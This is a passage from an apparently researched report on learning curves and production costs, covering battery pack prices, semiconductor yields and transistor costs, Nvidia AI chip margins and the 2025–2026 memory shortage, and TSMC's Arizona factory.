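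The price then started falling again. Energy Explained's *Batteries and Learning Curves* describes a 2019 MIT paper that ruled out prices below $143. The average was $139 in 2023, $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). Battery prices fell in 2025 even though metal prices rose. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the decline to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and the spread of cheaper lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells. Excess capacity reduces profit margins, as it did for solar panels, so the cost of making batteries may have fallen less than the price.

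LFP cells lower the floor because their cathodes contain no nickel or cobalt. Their share of the electric-car battery market rose from 6% in 2020 to 40% in 2023, according to Barwick and colleagues, and to more than 55% in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures relayed in Wissen Research's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Set for Strong Growth* (2026). In 2025 an LFP pack cost over 40% less per kilowatt-hour than the main alternative, a pack with nickel, manganese and cobalt cathodes.

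The switch to LFP alone could have lowered the average price considerably. If LFP packs always cost 60 and all others 100, raising the LFP share from 6% to 55% would cut the average by 20%, from 97.6 to 78. On an industry-wide experience curve, this would look like the effect of about one doubling of cumulative production, even though neither kind of battery had become cheaper. Barwick and colleagues' data end in 2020, before most of the switch, so their learning rate mainly describes the older chemistries.

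A change of materials matters most when the floor makes up much of the total cost. In the example above, materials account for 60 of the remaining 73 after five doublings, so further doublings could save at most 13 in total. A new chemistry that cut material costs by a third would save 20 at once.

### The price rise of 2026

BloombergNEF's December 2026 survey found that the average pack price had risen 5% to $117 per kilowatt-hour, only the second increase since 2010. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the previous year's price as $111 instead of $108, presumably because the survey restates old prices in current dollars. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reported that BloombergNEF had expected a 3% fall to $105. Adjusted for inflation, the actual price was about 8% higher than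 the forecast.

Pack prices for battery-electric cars rose by 2%, to $104 per kWh, while rack prices for stationary storage rose by 23%, to $89. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) explains that demand for storage in China exceeded expectations and left LFP cells in short supply, while materials also became more expensive. If cumulative production grew by 30%, roughly as fast as demand for car batteries grew in 2025, a learning rate of 19% would imply an 8% price drop. Storage racks would then be about a third more expensive than the curve predicted.

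Factors unrelated to production caused some of the overall increase. China reduced its tax rebates on exported batteries and introduced a consumption tax. Tariffs and the expense of building a domestic supply chain helped raise the average price in North America by 16%, to $145, compared with $88 in China. In Europe, where buyers had better access to Chinese batteries, prices fell by 4%.

Manufacturers can relieve a shortage by converting factories. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that LG Energy Solution, SK On, General Motors and Tesla cut their American output of car batteries to make more for storage, including for AI data centres. Conversion works when demand for one use grows faster than for another, but a surge in demand for every kind of battery would require new plants.

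BloombergNEF's head of battery supply chain research, Evelina Stoikou, told Kothari that prices had peaked in early 2026 and were now falling, and that shortages and policy changes rarely alter the trend over five or ten years. Her account does not fit storage cells well. As late as September, *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026) described a new round of increases by major manufacturers. The 2022 increase was temporary, and prices fell in each of the next three years, but the switch to LFP was still under way then. LFP now has most of the market, so further switching from nickel to iron cannot save as much.

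Sodium-ion cells, which use sodium in place of lithium, are one candidate for the next change of chemistry. They cost $80 per kilowatt-hour in China in 2026, compared with a survey average of $58 for LFP cells. If LFP prices stayed the same, sodium-ion cells would match them after about one and a half doublings of cumulative sodium-ion production at a learning rate of 19%, or after more than three at 9.2%.

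## Chip factories: yield, transistor cost and learning across firms

A new chip production line scraps much of its early output, as the Nevada battery factory did. As engineers fix the causes of defects, more of the chips work and each working chip costs less. This is a fairly pure example of learning by doing, but it explains only part of the long decline in chip costs. Much of the rest came from fitting more transistors, the tiny switches that process data, on the same area of silicon, which takes research and new equipment.

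A curve of computing per dollar merges the two processes. Only the first depends directly on how many chips a factory has made.

### How rising yield lowers the cost of a chip

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer, test them, and cut the wafer into separate chips, or dies. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether or not its dies work, so

cost per working chip = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

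Suppose a wafer costs $15,000 and holds 60 large dies. At a yield of 40%, 24 of them work, and each working die costs $625. If the yield rises to 80%, the wafer produces 48 working dies at $312.50 each. The cost per working die halves, although the wafer price and the design are unchanged.

Large chips have more to gain than small ones. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and a die works if none lands on it:

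Y = e^(−A·D)

Here Y is the yield, A the area of the die and D the defects per unit area. Raising the yield of an 8-square-centimetre die from 40% to 80% requires cutting D by about three quarters. The same cut in D would raise the yield of a 1-square-centimetre die from 89% to 97% and lower its cost by only 8%. Two products from one factory can therefore have very different learning rates. According to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), falling yields also limited the number of devices that chipmakers could profitably put on a chip.

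Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's life and less than 10% later. A rise in yield from 10% to 90% divides the cost per working chip by nine. At a learning rate of 20%, a ninefold fall in cost would take about ten doublings of cumulative production. Once yield reaches 90%, raising it further can lower the cost by at most another 10%. Consistent with this, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of memory chips, found that learning is strongest early in a chip's life.

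Engineers can also make the wafer cheaper by simplifying the process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, had poor yields with its first 3-nanometre process, N3B. Its replacement, N3E, used slightly larger features and reduced the number of layers printed with extreme ultraviolet light from 25 to 19 (Patel and Ahmad, 2022, *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*). This made production easier but slightly reduced the number of transistors per unit of area.

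### What memory makers learned from one another

For years, economists and officials assumed that the cost of chips fell 28% with each doubling of cumulative production. Irwin and Klenow traced this number through a chain of citations to a 1979 report by the US Commerce Department. The report used data from a bank's newsletter to compare average prices with total output for 1964 to 1975, without controlling for any other factors.

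Their own study used quarterly data on DRAM, the main working memory of computers. It covered shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992 and seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. One generation came in two versions, which made eight products. Firms kept their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model of competition,

c = p · (1 − s/ε)

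where c is a firm's cost, p the market price, s the firm's market share and ε the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. They set ε at 1.8, based on earlier estimates. A firm with 36% of the market then has costs equal to 80% of the price, and a firm with 9% has costs equal to 95%.

The correction matters because each generation began with one seller, which often faced up to 20 competitors later. In this model, going from one seller to 20 equal sellers lowers the price by 54% even if nobody's costs change. An estimate based on prices alone would include that whole drop as learning. The inferred cost also allows for the fact that a firm may sell a chip for less than it currently costs to make, because making it lowers the cost of later ones.

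To find out whose experience mattered, Irwin and Klenow replaced cumulative production in Wright's law with a weighted sum:

E = own output + α · (output of other firms in the same country) + γ · (output of firms abroad)

All outputs are cumulative. If α and γ were zero, firms would learn only from their own production, and if both were one, they would learn equally from everyone's. The estimates averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a chip made by another firm gave a firm about a third as much experience as a chip it made itself, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign firms. The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 14% to 29% across the eight products. Japanese firms learned at about the same rate as the others, although many Americans then believed they learned faster.

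These weights affect what a firm gains from expanding. Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips and its competitors have made 90 million. If competitors' output has a weight of 0.3, the firm's experience is 10 + 27 = 37 million chips. If the firm doubles its own total while the others stop, its experience grows to 47 million and its cost falls by about 7%. If every firm doubles its total, its cost falls by the full 20%. Industry-wide growth lowers a firm's costs much more than its own growth does, as long as knowledge continues to spread.

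Very little of this learning carried over from one generation of DRAM chips to the next. Experience with the previous generation made a substantial difference in only two of seven cases, the moves from 4 to 16 kilobits and from 256 kilobits to 1 megabit. Seven firms with no DRAM experience entered the market with the 64-kilobit chip, and five existing firms left. A generation lasted only three to five years, so a firm that got ahead by producing more soon had to start again.

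The estimates do not fully separate the effect of experience from that of time. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate fell only slightly, to 18%, but some of the individual rates changed a lot. The rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18% to 1%, while that for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. The average is therefore much more reliable than the rate for any one generation. It may still include some gains from research that firms did after production began, because Irwin and Klenow had no data on that research.

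Inferring costs from prices also causes errors when prices change for other reasons. After a 1986 trade agreement, Japan's government pressed its firms to make fewer chips, which raised prices. In the model, this appeared as a rise of about 25% in Japanese production costs for 64- and 256-kilobit chips, although the factories had not become worse at making them.

### Foundries and learning across borders

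Many companies now design chips but own no factories. They order wafers from foundries such as TSMC, which make chips that other firms design. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used a confidential survey of these buyers to estimate how foundries learn. The survey contains 17,089 quarterly responses from 2004 to 2019 and covers about a fifth of the wafers made for companies without factories. It excludes memory chips.

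The researchers again inferred costs from prices with a model of competition. They controlled for wages, the complexity of the wafer, and fixed differences between countries and technologies. Their estimate of the learning rate depended heavily on whose experience they counted:

| Experience included | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own output in the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
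| Also its output in other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also foreign output in the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The first estimate is low because of the way foundries enter a market. When Taiwan and Japan began to make 90-nanometre chips, their prices started high and fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which fell slowly. China's foundries may have gained much of the relevant experience from Taiwan and Japan before they sold any wafers. If they could learn only from their own production, the slow decline would suggest that experience hardly matters.

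In the full model, a wafer made abroad adds 0.14 times as much experience as one of the foundry's own. Suppose a newcomer has made 10,000 wafers and foreign foundries have made a million. Its experience is equivalent to 10,000 + 140,000 = 150,000 of its own wafers. Doubling its own output raises this by less than 7% and lowers its cost by about 2%. An estimate based only on the newcomer's output would therefore give a learning rate of about 2%, although every foundry in the example has a learning rate of 22%.

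A foundry thus learns about seven times as much from each wafer it makes as from each wafer made by a foreign foundry. But foreign foundries together have often made more than seven times as many wafers, so Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the foundry probably learns more from them in total. The researchers suggest that buyers and equipment makers spread the knowledge. If TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, improve a production step together, other foundries that buy from ASML may benefit too. Foundries also license technology and hire engineers from one another.

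The evidence for this cross-border learning is indirect, because it rests largely on the low prices at which followers enter. A government that subsidised only the first years of production could create the same pattern. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out for China, but they found similar prices in other follower countries. They also had to treat each country as a single foundry because the survey does not name the sellers. They acknowledge that part of what they estimate as learning from foreign production may come from better equipment from suppliers, which would not be learning by doing in the strict sense.

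The estimate could also be too low because the survey records prices per wafer, and buyers keep much of the gain when yield rises. In one contract, TSMC guaranteed a yield of only 65% on the first 300 wafers. If the yield then rose to 90% at the same wafer price, the buyer's cost per working chip would fall by 28%, but the survey would show no change.

Goldberg and colleagues found more carry-over between technologies than Irwin and Klenow did. They estimated that a wafer made in another technology added 0.18 times as much learning as one made in the same technology. But Irwin and Klenow counted only the preceding generation of memory chips, while Goldberg and colleagues counted everything a foundry had made in its other technologies. Foundries may also be better at reusing what they learn, since they run many processes side by side for different customers.

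A learning rate of about 22% is a reasonable estimate for an industry whose firms all expand and share knowledge. It is too high for a foundry that expands alone or has lost access to foreign suppliers. Goldberg and colleagues stress that spillovers depend on companies, which can refuse to share their best technology. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign help.

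### Fitting more transistors on a wafer

Yield learning lowers the cost of a particular chip. To see what happens between generations, one has to look at the cost of a transistor:

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (transistors per wafer × yield)

Each new chip generation, or node, traditionally made features 30% smaller, according to a presentation published by JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association. Each transistor was then 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide, so it took up about half the area and twice as many fit on a wafer. If the wafer cost the same to process, the cost per transistor fell by half.

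If each new node halves the cost of a transistor when wafer costs stay the same, and a node arrives every two years, the cost falls by 29% a year. If each node also made wafers 28% more expensive, the yearly decline would be 20%. Both figures fit the historical estimate in *Measuring Moore's Law*, a book chapter by the economist Kenneth Flamm, which puts the average decline in transistor manufacturing costs at 20 to 30% a year "while it lasted". In *Has Moore's Law Been Repealed?* (2017), Flamm attributes the pace of this decline to the adoption of new manufacturing technology and its effect on the cost of processing wafers.

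Plotting these costs against cumulative production still gives a good experience curve. Suppose the number of transistors per wafer doubles every two years, the cost per wafer stays constant, and cumulative wafer production grows by 10% a year. Cumulative transistor production then grows by about 56% a year, and the cost per transistor falls by 29% a year. Sahal's identity gives a learning rate of 42%. If cumulative production is counted in wafers instead of transistors, the learning rate is 92%.

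In this example the factory never gets better at processing a wafer, so neither number describes learning by doing. Counting transistors is especially misleading because a denser chip raises measured output and lowers measured cost at the same time. If a surge in orders doubled the cumulative number of wafers, the curves would predict a fall of 42% or 92% in the cost per transistor, but the actual cost would stay the same until someone developed a denser process.

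Historical curves for computing per dollar have this problem too, and they also reflect faster transistors, better chip designs and changes in the seller's margin. Demand contributes to these gains indirectly, because chip sales pay for research and for the next factory, but that takes years and the benefit depends on what the research finds. Irwin and Klenow's estimated learning rate of about 20% is a much better guide to how more production would affect the cost of an existing chip.

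### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

Wafers from the newest processes have become much more expensive. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives TSMC's prices up to the 3-nanometre node. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) collects later press reports, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* adds a rumoured price for A16, the 1.6-nanometre process. None of the recent figures comes from TSMC.

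| Node | Year or status | Reported price per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 90nm | 2004 | $2,000 |
| 28nm | 2014 | $3,000 |
| 10nm | 2016 | $6,000 |
| 7nm | 2018 | $10,000 |
| 5nm | 2020 | $16,000 |
| 3nm | 2025 reports | $18,000–27,000 |
| 2nm | 2025 reports | about $30,000 |
| A16 | rumour | $45,000 |

A more expensive wafer can still lower the cost per transistor if it holds enough transistors. But density gains have shrunk. Chen's forum post *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes* shows that, from the 5-nanometre node onwards, they fall short of the traditional doubling.

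The change in cost per transistor often depends on which density figure one uses. The wafer price rose by 60% between the 7- and 5-nanometre nodes. TSMC claimed that 84% more logic transistors would fit in the same area, which would have lowered the cost per transistor by 13%. Patel and Ahmad cite an analysis that put the actual density gain at about 52%, in which case the cost per transistor rose by 5%.

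For the move from 5 to 3 nanometres, they estimated that a wafer would cost about 35% more. In the best case, density improved by 56% and the cost per transistor fell by about 15%, which they called the weakest improvement for a major process in more than 50 years. A typical chip would gain only about 30% in density, so its cost per transistor would stay flat or rise slightly. The main obstacle was on-chip memory, whose cells did not shrink between the N5 (5-nanometre) and N3E (3-nanometre) processes.

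Others think that the decline ended much earlier. Or-Bach, who runs a company developing three-dimensional chips, quotes a 2023 conference talk in which Google's Milind Shah said that transistor cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's chart shows the cost of 100 million transistors as flat or rising since that node. This contradicts Patel and Ahmad's claim that 15% was the weakest improvement in 50 years, which implies larger improvements at the nodes between 28 and 5 nanometres. Or-Bach had predicted the stall in 2014, and his company would benefit if chipmakers turned to stacking chips instead of shrinking transistors.

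The newest evidence suggests that the cost per transistor is rising. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at the 5-nanometre node and will cost about $11 at A16. He is a market analyst, and his model is proprietary. He gives a range from the high single digits to the low teens for A16, and is more certain that the cost is rising than by how much.

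Factories account for much of the increase. According to Bajarin, the capacity to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at the 5-nanometre node and costs $28 to $30 billion at the 2-nanometre and A16 nodes. A factory of that size running at full capacity for five years processes 3 million wafers, so the investment comes to about $5,300 per wafer at the older node and about $9,700 at the newer ones. Chipmakers could reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment in the last major transition. They can reuse much less now because the newest nodes have a different transistor structure and, in some cases, power wiring on the back of the wafer.

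Accounts differ on how much more a wafer costs at the 2-nanometre node than at the 3-nanometre node. TrendForce relays two accounts that both price a 2-nanometre wafer at roughly $30,000, but one prices a 3-nanometre wafer at $20,000 and the other at $25,000 to $27,000. The increase is therefore either 50% or 10 to 20%. If density improved by 30%, the cost per transistor would rise by 15% with the 50% price increase, but fall by 8 to 15% with an increase of 10 to 20%. With a smaller gain in density, even a modest price increase could cancel the saving.

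The cost per transistor has clearly stopped halving with each node, and for typical designs it has probably been about flat since the 5-nanometre node. It is less certain whether the cost is now rising, because Bajarin's estimate concerns very large chips, which lose more to defects than small ones, and the reported wafer prices include TSMC's margin. Flamm warned in 2017 that private data on the chip industry were getting worse and that public American data did not exist, so outsiders cannot easily determine whether the cost is rising.

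Companies still pay for the newest nodes because their transistors are faster and use less power. For a data centre, computing per watt can matter more than the price of a transistor. Computing can therefore keep getting cheaper for a while even if transistors do not, though the cost of a finished AI chip also depends on its memory and packaging.

Wafers from established processes are getting more expensive too. TrendForce relays reports that TSMC would raise prices for its 3- to 7-nanometre processes by single-digit percentages in 2026, and TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) confirms that the company is raising prices yearly. TSMC had been producing 7-nanometre wafers for about seven years by then, so experience should have made them cheaper to process. But its advanced production lines were full, it had few competitors, and it had to pay for more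 expensive factories abroad.

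## Nvidia's AI chips: manufacturing cost against sale price

Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for training and running AI models, sells them for several times what they cost to make. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that one B200, a chip for data centres, costs about $6,400 to make, against a reported price of $30,000 to $40,000 (*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). The price could therefore fall a long way without any drop in manufacturing cost, or stay the same even if that cost doubled.

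### What a B200 costs to make

The B200 has two large logic dies, which do the calculations, and 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the dies with data quickly. TSMC makes the dies and joins them to the memory on a densely wired base, a step called advanced packaging.

| Part of the cost | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
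| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing (the remainder) | $500 | 8% |

Hardly any of these costs are public, so Epoch AI used ranges from company disclosures, press reports and analysts who take chips apart. It priced a wafer at $17,000 and assumed that 40 to 70% of the dies work, with 60% the most likely yield. If a wafer holds 60 dies of this size, 36 work at that yield, and two working dies cost $944, close to the figure in the table.

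Packaging has its own yield, which Epoch AI estimated at 65 to 95%. A failed package can't be taken apart, so its dies and memory are lost with it. At a yield of 80%, the $3,800 of dies and memory in each good chip costs $3,800 / 0.8 = $4,750, so failed packages add $950. Epoch AI gives a range of $420 to $1,700 for this added cost. Yields were low when production began on Blackwell, the B200's generation, and have since improved.

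If learning by doing raised the die yield from 60% to 90% and the packaging yield from 80% to 100%, each chip would cost about $1,250 less to make. That saving is 20% of the manufacturing cost but less than 4% of a $35,000 price.

The $6,400 manufacturing cost excludes Nvidia's research and software, as well as networking equipment and the rest of the server. But it includes suppliers' profits, because Nvidia pays the memory maker's sale price. If memory makers had a 50% gross margin, the $2,900 of memory would cost them $1,450 to produce. An experience curve based on Nvidia's costs would therefore still reflect changes in its suppliers' margins.

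### How far the price could fall without any learning

Price, cost and gross margin are related by

price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

When the margin is high, a small change in it moves the price a lot. At a constant manufacturing cost, if the margin falls from 80% to 75%, the price falls by 20%, as much as it would after one doubling of cumulative production at a 20% learning rate. If the margin falls from 20% to 15%, the price falls by only 6%.

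At a price of $35,000, the B200's gross margin is about 82%. If competition pushed that margin down to 25%, closer to an ordinary manufacturer's, the price would fall by 76%, to about $8,500, without any learning. At a 40% margin, the price would fall by 70%. For Wright's law to produce a 76% decline at a learning rate of 20%, cumulative production would have to double more than six times.

Nvidia's margins may already have affected prices in this way. Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024), in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, put the gross margin on the previous generation's H100 above 85%. If the margin fell to 80% with the B200, buyers paid at least a quarter less for each dollar of manufacturing cost. But the drop may not be real, because the two margins come from different analysts. Nvidia also sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, whose other parts probably carry lower margins. The company's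 overall gross margin was about 73% when Epoch AI made its estimate.

Chip prices are also a poor guide to the price of computing. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity rose from about $18 billion with the H100's generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with its successor, Vera Rubin, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Revenue rose partly because Nvidia sells more of the surrounding equipment. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as the last version of Blackwell. If so, the price of the hardware per unit of output fell by about 95%, even though the hardware for a gigawatt became 60% more expensive.

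The 30-fold gain is the seller's claim and may hold only for work that suits the new system. On the same call, Nvidia also claimed a 35-fold fall in the cost of a token, the unit of text that a model processes. The two claims can hardly refer to the same comparison, because a system that costs more per megawatt and produces 30 times as much would cut the cost per token by less than 30-fold. The gain, whatever its true size, came mainly from a new design.

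### Memory's growing share of the cost

Memory has become the largest cost in nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for the chips they design rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic dies stayed at 13 to 14%. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

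Memory's share was 48 to 56% at the start and 60 to 67% at the end, allowing only for uncertainty about the cost of memory. The ranges overlap if the cost of every other component was also at an extreme, which is unlikely. Memory's share almost certainly rose, but perhaps not by exactly 11 points.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to chips that carry more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and the later B300 has 288. If memory makes up half the cost of a chip, doubling the amount of memory raises the chip's total cost by half, assuming prices stay the same. This would look like negative learning on a curve of cost per chip, even though nothing had become harder to make.

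### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Advanced packaging was the first component to run short. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity for AI chips. TSMC expanded its capacity, and the shortage eased during 2025. By the second half of that year, the designers were using almost the entire supply of HBM, and its three main makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had effectively sold out.

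The same companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. For HBM, they had almost no other buyers left to outbid. The solar industry met a similar limit when it became the largest user of polysilicon.

Memory makers responded by moving production lines from ordinary memory to HBM and server memory, which spread the shortage to phones and personal computers. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) cites the market research firm TrendForce, which put the rise in contract prices for conventional DRAM at 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast another 55 to 60% for the next quarter. If that forecast was right, prices reached 2.2 to 2.4 times their starting level in six months. At the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow estimated for DRAM, cumulative production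 would have to double nearly four times to offset that rise.

In July 2026, Han (2026) reported in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* that memory prices were still rising, faster than expected, and that older chips were becoming more expensive too. TrendForce forecast a slower rise of 10 to 15% for the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Long-term contracts restrained some of the increase. Nearly half of the DRAM sold was under contracts that limit the price, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026), a Russian report on TrendForce's research. DRAM makers' revenue still grew by 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion, mainly because of higher prices.

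Memory supply was slow to respond. By early 2026, memory makers had almost used up their stocks, so shipments could grow only about as fast as wafer production. New capacity requires new factories, which take years to build, as Dagens PS's *Nvidia varnar* (2026) notes. Makers also lacked parts and capacity for packaging and testing, and could not easily switch their wafer lines between products, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026).

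Memory makers also chose to limit supply. TrendForce described their output strategies as disciplined, and in October 2026 *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that they were still restricting shipments. Industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. That figure probably describes the supply left for buyers outside the data-centre business, because it would be strange for companies to cut their total output that much when prices are so high.

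TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will grow by 50% in 2027. These forecasts imply that spending on memory would more than double while spending on everything else would fall by 9%. Such a fall is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast that its own revenue will grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, so the 68% may well be too high.

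### How the shortage affects the cost of AI chips

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in August 2026 that the AI buildout was largely responsible for the "extreme pricing conditions in memory" the company faced.

At first, Nvidia absorbed much of the extra cost. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia was honouring existing orders at the agreed prices, and expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71 and 72% in one quarter. Its cost per dollar of sales would then rise by about 13%, from 25.2 cents to about 28.5 cents. A learning curve based on the prices in those orders would not show this increase. Nvidia planned to charge more from early 2027, and Dagens PS relays reports of server price increases of over 15% for some large customers.

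Newer memory could raise the cost further. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Epoch AI assumed $14 to $17 per gigabyte for the older memory in the B200. HBM4 is faster, so scarcity doesn't explain the whole price difference. At the HBM4 prices, 192 gigabytes would cost $4,600 to $8,400. With the B200's other costs unchanged and a packaging yield of 80%, the whole chip would cost about $8,500 to $13,300 to make. At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative production would have to double between one and slightly more than three times to offset that increase. A chip that cost $13,300 to make and sold for $35,000 would still have a gross margin of 62%.

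Few in the industry expect the shortage to ease soon. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales at least until its fiscal year ends in January 2028. TrendForce forecasts that quarterly price increases for conventional DRAM will shrink during 2027, to between 0 and 5% in each of the last two quarters. On its forecasts, prices would end the year between 8 and 31% higher than they began it. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027.

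Memory makers' costs may have continued to fall with production experience while their prices doubled, so the shortage is not evidence that memory has become more expensive to make. But a company that buys memory to build AI chips has to pay the higher price, and the surge in demand has raised that company's costs more than any learning has lowered them.

### Whether high margins pay for later savings

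Nvidia's accounts only partly support the defence that high margins pay for the research and factories that make later chips cheaper. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion and production costs of $24.1 billion, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. It had operating expenses of $8.4 billion, which include all of its research, and returned about three times as much, nearly $26 billion, to shareholders. It returned another $28.1 billion in the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

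Nvidia could have covered its production costs and operating expenses that quarter with revenue of $32.5 billion. It could therefore have charged 66% less without cutting research. Its gross margin would then have been 26%, about the ordinary manufacturer's margin assumed above.

This calculation leaves out the incentive profits provide. Nvidia had to pay for research before it knew how well the chips would sell, and a company that expected only to break even would have had little reason to take the risk. High margins also give customers a reason to design their own chips, as Google, Amazon and OpenAI have done. In November 2026, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to compete with such chips, and Kress did not answer directly.

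The argument is stronger for factories than for research. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and production capacity grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. Kress said that Nvidia might also pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. Epoch AI cites reports that customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines to equip them. Guaranteed orders reduce the risk to memory makers that new factories will open just as demand falls. In the meantime, the same contracts reserve scarce memory for Nvidia and leave less for other buyers.

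## TSMC in Arizona: moving production know-how to a new site

TSMC's first factory in Arizona began selling chips at the end of 2024. The factory had no production experience of its own, but TSMC had a great deal. A company can expand without giving up its low costs if that kind of experience carries over to new factories; otherwise, each one has to repeat the expensive early part of the learning curve.

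Wright's law gives a rough measure of what is at stake. If a share φ of the parent's experience carries over, the new site's starting cost, relative to the parent's, is

φ^(−w)

At a learning rate of 20%, a site that inherits half of its parent site's experience starts with costs 25% higher than the parent's. If it inherits a tenth, its costs start about twice as high. If it inherits none and has made 10,000 wafers when the parent has made a million, its costs are 4.4 times as high.

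### The Arizona record

TSMC planned to start full production at its first Arizona factory in 2024, but could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, according to Fortune's *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). Workers also struggled with safety and management problems. The company moved the start to 2025, and later postponed its second factory from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan, and The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from there.

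Fortune reported in October 2024 that early yields at TSMC's Arizona factory were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. If the Taiwanese yield was 80%, each working chip from Arizona would be about 5% cheaper for the same wafer cost. In the Tribune's *TSMC Arizona project yields profit amid water and labour challenges*, a Taiwanese official says the smooth trial run surprised TSMC.

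These yields are the best evidence that the factory started with most of the experience gained in Taiwan, although they come from TSMC and the process was no longer new, as Taiwan had made 5-nanometre chips since 2020. According to TSMC's *YED*, a job advertisement for yield engineers, the first Arizona factory uses the 5-nanometre process and its 4-nanometre variant, the second will make 3-nanometre chips from the second half of 2027, and the third will make 2-nanometre chips by 2030. Each process reaches Arizona about four or five years after it enters production in Taiwan, when engineers there have fixed most of its faults.

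Profits have been much less steady than this record suggests. The quarterly figures below combine results from CNews' *В 100 раз рухнула прибыль американского завода TSMC* (2025), The Tribune and 聯合新聞網's *台積電美國廠獲利爆發 前三季大賺539億、年增逾10倍*. The values for the first and last quarters of 2025 were calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

| Quarter | TSMC Arizona's profit, NT$ billion |
|---|---|
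| Q1 2025 | 0.5 |
| Q2 2025 | 4.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.04 |
| Q4 2025 | about 11 |
| Q1 2026 | 18.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 17.3 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.9 |
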